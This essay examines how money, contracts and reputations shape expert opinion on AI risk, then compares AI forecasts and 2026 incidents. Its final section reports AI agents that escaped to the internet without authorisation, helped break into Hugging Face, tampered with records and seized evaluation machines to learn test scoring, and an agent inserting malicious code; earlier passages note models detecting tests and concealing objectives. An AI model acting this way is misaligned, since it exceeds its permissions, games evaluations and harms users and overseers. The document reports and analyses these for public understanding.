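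In Playtech's figures for the Cybernews poll, 39.2 percent wanted to slow development and another 15.7 percent wanted to pause it, a total of 54.9 percent. A further 25.5 percent wanted to keep the present pace. These percentages fit 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102 who answered the question. Even if those 102 were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be almost 10 percentage points, so the poll can't establish that a majority of the field wants a slowdown. Playtech does not give the number of people Cybernews invited, so nobody can calculate even the wide range of results that non-response leaves possible.

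The Cybernews poll seems to show more support for slowing down than the 34 percent in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, but the two figures can't be used to measure a change in opinion. AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen, and the samples also differ. Opinion may well have shifted in the 22 months between the two surveys.

When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose misuse by people, 28.2 percent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4 percent chose AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The last figure is about seven times the 3 percent who named existential risk in the open-ended survey. Some of the difference must come from the format, because a short list reminds people of dangers they might not have mentioned. The two answers also differ in meaning,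 since AI can pursue unintended goals without threatening anyone's existence.

The answers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are the most puzzling. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply. By that definition, 22.3 percent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five, for a total of 66 percent. But 52.4 percent also said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must hold both views. Some of them may expect the breakthrough within five years, but any who think AGI already exists have contradicted themselves.

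## How employers, funders and reputations shape what experts say

The experts the public hears from speak under their own names, unlike people who answer surveys in private, and most of them have an employer or a funder they could offend. This can distort the debate by affecting who enters and stays in the field, what people feel free to say, and what they come to believe.

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may turn down a job at OpenAI, and someone who finds the idea silly is unlikely to apply to a safety non-profit. To detect this kind of selection, a researcher could record people's views before they join an organisation and later compare those who stayed with those who left. Pressure on speech leads people to say less about their beliefs without changing them. Researchers could look for it by comparing what people say by name with what they say anonymously, or by checking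 whether criticism increases after a contract stops binding them. An employer may also change people's beliefs, through colleagues, loyalty or the wish to think well of their own work. Showing this would require following the same people for years, ideally alongside similar people who had turned down the same job.

Most of the well-documented cases concern speech, because contracts and dismissals leave a paper trail and a slow change of heart usually doesn't.

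### Papers and exit agreements

Employers also put pressure on experts whose concerns about AI are not about extinction. Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw her paper on the faults of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work.

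Safety researchers describe something similar at OpenAI. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former employee who feared retaliation recalls an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for anything unflattering. He says their comments were mostly about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its dangers. These accounts are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check them. If they are right, OpenAI's published research could lean towards optimism even if every paper was accurate.

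OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a financial reason not to criticise the company. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. Employees normally keep such units for good once they vest. But people who left OpenAI had to sign a release, and the company's documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of anyone who refused. The release included a promise never to criticise OpenAI and barred people from revealing that promise. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which they could turn their units into cash.

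Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. The terms became public that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. Before the terms became public, outsiders could not tell whether former staff rarely criticised OpenAI because they were content or because they had signed.

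In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop demanding promises of silence and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to accept open criticism and not to punish people who went public after the other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while Neel Nanda, then at DeepMind, used his name. This difference would be expected if people at OpenAI felt less free to speak, but the numbers are far too small to compare the two companies.

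Fear of damaging their careers can discourage experts from speaking even after contractual restrictions end. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode, wrote that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI bill. OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing at the time, defended its subpoenas as part of that case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly replied that "this doesn't seem great", and said that writing this was "possibly a risk to my whole career". The pressure did not stop him from speaking, but if a senior employee thought such mild criticism might endanger his career, junior colleagues have probably withheld stronger criticism.

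California has since put part of the 2024 letter into law. SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

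The Californian law does little for public debate because it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or inside the company. It would probably not protect a researcher who trains models and says on social media that his employer is risking people's lives.

### People who leave and people who stay

Jacob Coxon did that in September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he accused both companies, and strict regulation of the industry would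 presumably lower the value of that equity.

Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right. Coxon's inside knowledge supports only part of his warning. He could report at first hand that models now routinely recognise when somebody is testing them, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His worry about what the pressure to race would lead to is a forecast, and outsiders can judge much of the reasoning behind it themselves.

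Coxon's posts also touch on all three kinds of distortion. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that reproduces them at length, includes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. That would be an example of pressure on speech. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* includes his comparison of the two companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves. The difference might come from whom each company hires or from what people learn to think once they are there. Coxon leaned towards the second explanation when he told Mills that there was sometimes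 "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. These are one man's impressions from a few months at Anthropic.

After Coxon quit Anthropic, Evan Hubinger read Coxon's posts and publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, but he stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, presents both men as having considered the same argument, that stopping alone only hands the lead to somebody less careful, and having reached opposite decisions about working at a lab that follows it. If that is right, a resignation is much better evidence of what someone thinks one person should do about the danger than of how large they think the danger is.

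People also resign over narrower complaints. Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within weeks. His complaint was about one company's priorities and didn't rule out working for a rival, whereas Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether.

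People who leave AI companies are not a representative sample of those who have worked there. Most people change jobs for ordinary reasons and publish nothing. Someone who leaves feeling reassured has no story to give a journalist, while a resignation by someone who is alarmed can reach a huge audience. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views for Coxon's. Money also affects when people leave. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares, so people with the same worries whose equity has not yet vested may be waiting.

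The people who stay at a company are also a biased sample. Some stay because they are not worried, some because they think they can do more good inside, and some because they need the salary. A company may also move the most worried employees into safety teams, where they talk mainly to each other. Employees also voice concern publicly without leaving, as more than 1,300 did by signing the letter of July 2026. Researchers could compare those who leave with those who stay more fairly by asking everyone who worked at a company in a given year the same question anonymously, including people who left quietly.

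### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Coxon's description of Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the company's own explanation for a change it made earlier in 2026. In February, it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included a commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that older versions of the policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability, listed the safety and security measures that each level required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not meet them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when a model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle.

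One reason Anthropic gave was that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. It had also found it hard to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. A rule of the form "if the model can do this, we must do that" doesn't work well when nobody can establish what the model can do. The company has replaced the old rule with published reports that assess the risk from its models.

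In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity defended the company's move away from hard commitments, which they expected to upset people. They pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later abandon.

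People disagree about whether that impression was the readers' mistake. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said a company promises to delay its AI "if needed" until the safeguards are ready. The commenter admitted that this did not explicitly mention a company pausing alone, but thought it would be strange if it included the unstated exception "unless other groups are not also delaying". Someone who joined Anthropic or publicly praised it because of the policy could reasonably have read the policy the same way.

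The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the company is basically giving up hard commitments and will release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for release reasonable. He credits the old policy with real achievements. It led to somewhat stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and SB 53 and a New York law later made such frameworks mandatory. But he says the policy produced no agreement about how dangerous particular models are, and that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

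Both the honest and the self-interested explanations fit these facts. Anthropic had said in advance that it might withdraw the promise if others did not match it, and they did not. Withdrawing it also removed an obstacle to releasing products, and about three months later Anthropic (2026) filed a confidential draft of its share prospectus. The timing does not prove the motive. Better evidence would come from listing every revision of the policy and checking whether any of them cost Anthropic money. Outsiders can try this because Anthropic (2026) keeps the policy on a public page, which it updated again in May.

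### Warnings in a share prospectus

Critics of AI companies often suspect that the companies' warnings about AI's dangers are a form of advertising, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". In this account, AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products will be, present themselves as the responsible people who must build them first, and use the danger to justify going faster. Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied that their product was dangerous. Coxon denied that the fear about AI was a marketing stunt.

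Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 offers a partial test of whether its warnings about AI are marketing, because a company talks to investors under different rules. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists more specific admissions. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are might decline. It also wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. It is hard to see how admitting that it may lose the ability to check its models would help a company sell them, even if warnings about their power may attract buyers.

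Another explanation is that companies selling shares have to disclose the risks, and one that leaves out a known danger invites lawsuits if the danger materialises. Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Most of those pages cover risks other than runaway AI, and listing a harm doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is.

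In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz sees the opposite fault in the same document. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. Nolan reports that Amodei, the chief executive, has put his own p(doom) at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor who read only that advanced AI might pose existential risks would be unlikely to guess so high a figure. Critics therefore accuse the same company of both hyping the danger and hiding it. It could do both, if it stressed the power of its technology to customers and governments and played down the likelihood of disaster to shareholders. Testing this would require comparing its statements to these audiences from the same months.

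Anthropic's listing made its founders' financial stake easy to see. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion, which would leave them with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

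Many Anthropic employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so until then their wealth depends on a price that moves quickly. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell below it the following Tuesday. An employee who knows something alarming now has a share price to consider when deciding whether to mention it. This effect may later reverse, since employees who have sold their shares have less to lose by speaking. United States law also protects employees of listed companies who report that their company has misled its investors, and Anthropic's employees did not have that protection in the same way while the company was private.

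On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure (message reproduced in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This sounds stronger than the policy Anthropic had adopted nine months earlier. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. The promise is compatible with that position only because it lets Anthropic judge when it is confident enough.

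### Donors, forums and peer review

People outside the companies also depend on whoever funds them. Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the AI safety field produces and spreads its ideas. They argue that effective altruists, people who worry about existential risk, and people who give great weight to the far future have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They say four activities hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

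They illustrate this with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a reading group that discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes career advice from the same community. She ends up at a company building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. At each step, people who find the ideas unconvincing are likely to drop out, and those who remain hear more from one another. Selection and change of belief are hard to separate because they happen together.

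The study maps the community's institutions but doesn't measure whether opinion within it is narrower than in other young fields. Its members have disagreed sharply, as Christiano did with Yudkowsky and the eight DeepMind researchers did over the 43 points. They come much closer to agreeing that the question is worth devoting a career to. For an outsider, the fact that safety researchers take the risk seriously is therefore only weak evidence that it is serious, since that concern is largely why they entered the field. What they say about particular arguments deserves rather more weight.

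Funding is also concentrated. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A small group of donors with similar views also funds much of the training of new researchers. Staff also move between these kinds of organisations. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and two other organisations close to effective altruism. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the question of what METR or a similar group would find did the most to bring the two sides together. A sceptic who distrusts METR because of these ties would learn less from the answer.

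An obvious worry is that researchers study what a few funders like. Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, "misguided", and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work in that area, joked in a paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this research, so the enthusiasm did meet resistance, though from an employer rather than a funder.

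Peer review is the usual remedy for such fashions, but much safety research skips it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the normal places. They told him that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, since peer review is useful because it reaches people a researcher wouldn't have chosen. Many publish on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members and can't get in just by working on alignment professionally.

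A group of researchers quoted in Transformer thinks this has already affected the study of scheming. They write that most of the alarming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who know each other well and expect very powerful AI soon. They compare this to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in chimpanzees saw it in gestures that others read differently. They want more careful experiments because they take scheming seriously.

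People in the field give practical reasons for bypassing peer review and hiring through personal networks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, says it is quicker to hire people he already knows. These reasons explain why the field works as it does, but they don't show that its results need less checking. Someone who expects catastrophe within a few years has an unusually strong reason to want errors found quickly.

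Some funders have offered prizes for arguments challenging their own views. In 2022 the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed, published its own probabilities, including a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed those probabilities by enough. The fund collapsed that November with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest and awarded $225,000 in 2023. One of its two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who also co-wrote the critique of counting arguments, for an essay against another popular reason for expecting disaster. The other went to three economists who argued that investors were not expecting transformative AI soon.

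The prizes are good evidence that these funders wanted to hear objections. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of Coefficient Giving's influence. But the funders chose the questions and the judges, and people who enter such contests have usually read enough of the forums to write in their style. A funder could publish its estimates and grants before and after each contest, so that others could see whether good objections changed what it funded.

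Anthropic's stock market listing will probably change who funds the field. The company matches shares that employees give away, and more than 60 current and former staff have promised to donate at least a tenth of their income, Dagens PS reports. Their donations could end the field's dependence on one foundation, but could also leave groups that assess Anthropic dependent on money made by Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in the company and moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That addresses their own financial incentive, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success.

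### When a motive matters

Everybody in this debate has something to gain. AI companies gain if people believe that their products are immensely powerful and responsibly managed. Groups that campaign about extinction risk would lose donors and staff if the danger turned out to be small. Academics compete for students and attention. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, so a professor who takes it up will have plenty of them. A professor who ridicules it can expect attention from reporters.

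Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun worked for Meta while he argued that AI would be safe, and has since founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to language models. His claim that language models lack essential parts is now also a reason to invest in his company. Fei-Fei Li was building an AI start-up, World Labs, when she opposed SB 1047.

Dates help show whether an employer shaped an expert's views. LeCun had taken both positions in public by 2023, years before AMI Labs existed, so the company can't have caused them, although it may make them harder for him to give up. His job at Meta could have influenced them, since he held it throughout. Hinton's warnings grew louder after he left Google, but by his own account his beliefs had also changed shortly before, so we can't tell whether he was speaking more freely or had become more worried.

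An expert's employer or funding doesn't refute their argument, because people can check an argument without trusting whoever made it. Russell's coffee robot does better by pressing the button no matter who pays Russell's salary, and the objection to counting arguments would be just as strong if a chip maker had commissioned it. Motives matter when people have to take somebody's word. METR's figure for how much faster AI development had become at Anthropic is based partly on evidence that the company withheld, so readers have to consider what figure each organisation would have preferred.

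How strongly a statement counts as evidence depends on how much more often the speaker would make it if it were true than if it were false. The invented figures below describe three people who know whether a system is dangerous and may or may not warn the public.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Effect of a warning on the odds of danger | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
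| Free to speak | 80% | 10% | 8 times higher | 4.5 times lower |
| Bound by an exit agreement | 10% | 1% | 10 times higher | 1.1 times lower |
| Depends on alarm for income | 95% | 70% | 1.4 times higher | 6 times lower |

When an exit agreement bars someone from criticizing a former employer, their silence is almost no evidence that they have no concerns. This is why OpenAI's old terms did damage even to people who had no complaint. A warning from someone under such an agreement is slightly stronger evidence than one from a colleague who is free to speak. Warnings from someone whose position depends on alarm should move a listener only a little, but a statement from them that a danger had passed would be strong evidence.

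By this standard, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence deserves a lot of weight. He leads the relevant work, so he would know, and the admission went against the interests of his employer, which was about to sell shares. His estimate of the chance of extinction is equally against Anthropic's interests and probably as sincere, but it deserves less weight because his job does not let him observe the answer.

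## Rival forecasts and real incidents, 2025 and 2026

No one can yet observe whether a superintelligence would escape control, but in April 2025 two groups published forecasts detailed enough for later events to count as evidence for or against them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents did, on a small scale, some of the things pessimists had long predicted.

### Two forecasts

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues, is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By the end of 2026, its AI systems have doubled the pace of its algorithmic progress, which is how fast it learns to get more ability from the same computing power. By March 2027, an AI writes code better than any person and the pace is four times normal. By September, the pace is about fifty times normal, and the AI doing the research has acquired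 goals that nobody intended. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI kills almost everyone around 2030. In the other, the company slows down and returns to a system it can monitor, and a small committee ends up in charge of a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations then have to reorganise around them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, since their owners had to redesign the buildings first. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI's abilities can advance far ahead of its use, because AI systems need experience of real work to become good at most of it.

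The two groups disagree about causes more than about any particular date. In *AI 2027*, AI first takes over AI research, which happens inside one company and needs no customers or regulatory approval, so most of the usual delays don't apply. Kokotajlo's group also expects a much cleverer system to outwit the people and programs that watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people get most of their power from tools, so people with good AI tools can remain a match for AI. They would control AI with familiar computer security methods, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs.

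In their joint article of November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment is unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that companies should be more open about their work, and that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside one company, would be bad enough that governments should watch for it. Most usefully, they agreed that they expect AI to behave like a normal technology until somebody builds what they called strong AGI, roughly AI that can stand in for people in every kind of task. None of them would call AI normal if strong AGI were built and deployed soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether strong AGI is coming soon.

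*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025 that its authors later graded, and they found that progress on the measurable ones was about two thirds as fast as the scenario had predicted. By autumn 2026, events had caught up on the measure most important to the scenario, the speed-up in AI development. METR reported that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which matches the speed-up at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company. The match is loose because METR's figure is uncertain and compares one period with another, whereas the scenario compares progress with and without AI's help. The scenario also depends on the speed-up growing from twofold to fiftyfold within a year, which remains untested.

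*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to score, because a forecast of slow change over decades could still prove right after many surprising months. Some evidence supports it. In a November interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict a gap between ability and use, although revenue growth can slow for many other reasons.

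Other evidence fits their view less well. They had argued that test scores are weak evidence about real work, but the Center for AI Safety runs a test based on freelance jobs that take about ten hours. Christiano said in a November lecture that AI systems had done under 2 percent of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now did about 40 percent (Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026)). This test is much closer to real work than an exam is. However, a freelance job usually comes with a written brief and ends with a product that someone can inspect, and many salaried jobs have neither.

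The fastest progress was in mathematics. Christiano told his audience that AI had achieved more there in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his answer: machine learning resembles mathematics but is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, while also attracting far more money and attention. This comparison is central to the dispute between the two forecasts. A computer can check a proof, and a theorem can be true without anyone adopting it, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly exist in mathematics. *AI 2027* has the better model of AI research if that research is similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor have the better model if researchers must wait weeks for each experiment and learn from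 how customers use each system.

### Dates that moved both ways

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and Lifland's was later. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to around 2030, because AI was advancing more slowly than in the story. In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier. An important reason was METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They now thought this length was doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed.

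A small change in that rate changes the forecast a lot. Going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings. That would take nearly five years at seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, but less than three years at four months per doubling.

Many forecasters changed their forecasts again after METR's November report. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now put the intelligence explosion in 2027, so after 19 months of revisions Kokotajlo had returned to the year in his title. Patel, who has interviewed many people in the industry, predicts that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

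Kokotajlo's changes of direction may look like indecision, but nobody should be able to predict which way a consistent forecaster will move next.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved the other way, pushing back their date for the first "weakly general" AI from April 2027 to August 2028. The question's requirements may partly explain the change. A single system has to pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on two written tests, and learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. Companies have little reason to build and demonstrate such a system, so the date could move later because nobody is attempting the test, even while AI gets better at work that people pay for.

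Mowshowitz thought people had revised their views too much in November, partly because they had revised them too little before. He advised readers to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for life to still look mostly normal in 2029. If 2027 passes quietly, he expects critics to call the forecasters discredited, but he thinks the forecasters should lose only a little credibility.

Suppose one forecaster gives an intelligence explosion in 2027 a 40 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. If it doesn't happen, the odds on who is the better forecaster shift toward the second by a factor of only 1.65, because the first had given that outcome 60 percent and the second 99. If it does happen, they shift toward the first by a factor of 40. One quiet year should therefore lower our confidence in the first forecaster only a little, but three or four in a row, with the same forecast each time, would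 lower it a lot.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without designing its goals or being able to read them. They compare this to evolution, which selected ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced descendants who invented sweeteners with no energy in them. In their view, a superintelligence with goals that odd would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and it would win any conflict. They add that people would not get a second attempt. They propose an international ban on building superintelligence, backed by force if necessary.

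Other people who take the danger seriously objected, mostly to the certainty in the title. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the transition to advanced AI, thought the comparison with evolution was weak because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a system many times during training, and correct it. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, complained that the argument needs a sudden jump to superintelligence, which the book barely defends. If AI improves in small steps, people can study each system before they build a slightly stronger one. Christiano had replied to "AGI Ruin" in much the same way three years earlier.

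The book's politics also drew criticism. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Soares on his podcast, found him too pessimistic about the technology but surprisingly optimistic that governments would stop everyone from building it (Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*). The two views can be consistent, because someone who is nearly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone has more reason to try an unlikely treaty than someone who thinks careful engineering might work.

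Christiano has since moved closer to the book's view on speed. In September 2026 he wrote that the first six months after AI research is fully automated could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be almost twenty times the average pace of those years. He stresses how uncertain the evidence is, but this forecast is much closer to a sudden jump than the four years of visible growth he described in 2018. He still thinks that precautions could greatly reduce the risk, so he does not share the book's near certainty.

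### What the agents did, and what people made of it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 internal agents reached the internet without authorisation, and that many of them helped break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also tampered with records and took over the computers running their evaluation. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. In a separate evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to insert malicious code into open-source software (Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*).

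Agents from two leading companies had taken harmful steps that nobody had asked for, and in the larger incident many copies had worked together. The damage was limited, and the incidents didn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have resisted a serious attempt to stop them.

Christiano read the incidents as early confirmation of an old theory that companies, by training agents to earn as much reward as possible, could lead those agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. In September 2026 he wrote that the public evidence suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In October he called the damage so far "very small-scale harms", but said that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher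 Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The introduction to his November lectures summarises his view that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large differences, and the comparison is only as strong as the reasons for expecting more capable agents to do both.

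Hinton compared the summer's events to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In a Guardian interview relayed by the Hungarian news site 444, he said that AI's Chernobyl might come this year or next. He had in mind a worldwide power cut, or a hack that stops the global payment system for a week. He thought such an accident would be terrible but that people would recover, and that it would finally bring the world's leaders, apart from Trump, to their senses in time. Christiano, by contrast, worries that the accident after a small one may be impossible to recover from.

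LeCun's earlier arguments support a different interpretation of the attack. He already thought language models were unsafe and expected better designs to replace them. On that view, the attack is a good reason to abandon language models but weak evidence about AI in general. However, companies have responded by repairing these models and continuing to build on them, so their faults will matter until something replaces them.

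Narayanan and Kapoor would naturally see the incident as a security failure. The agents had more access than they needed and nobody noticed soon enough, which are ordinary problems with standard remedies. They argued in 2025 that an AI which pursues instructions in absurd or harmful ways would reveal this in minor tasks, long before anybody trusted it with important ones. The incident partly supports this, because the agents revealed the problem during a test. But the test itself caused the harm, which weakens any argument that relies on catching faults before a system is put to use. OpenAI also presumably knew the standard security methods and still failed to apply them well enough.

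Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, accepts that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and misinformation worse. Antena 3 reports that he still sees no credible scenario in which humanity goes extinct soon.

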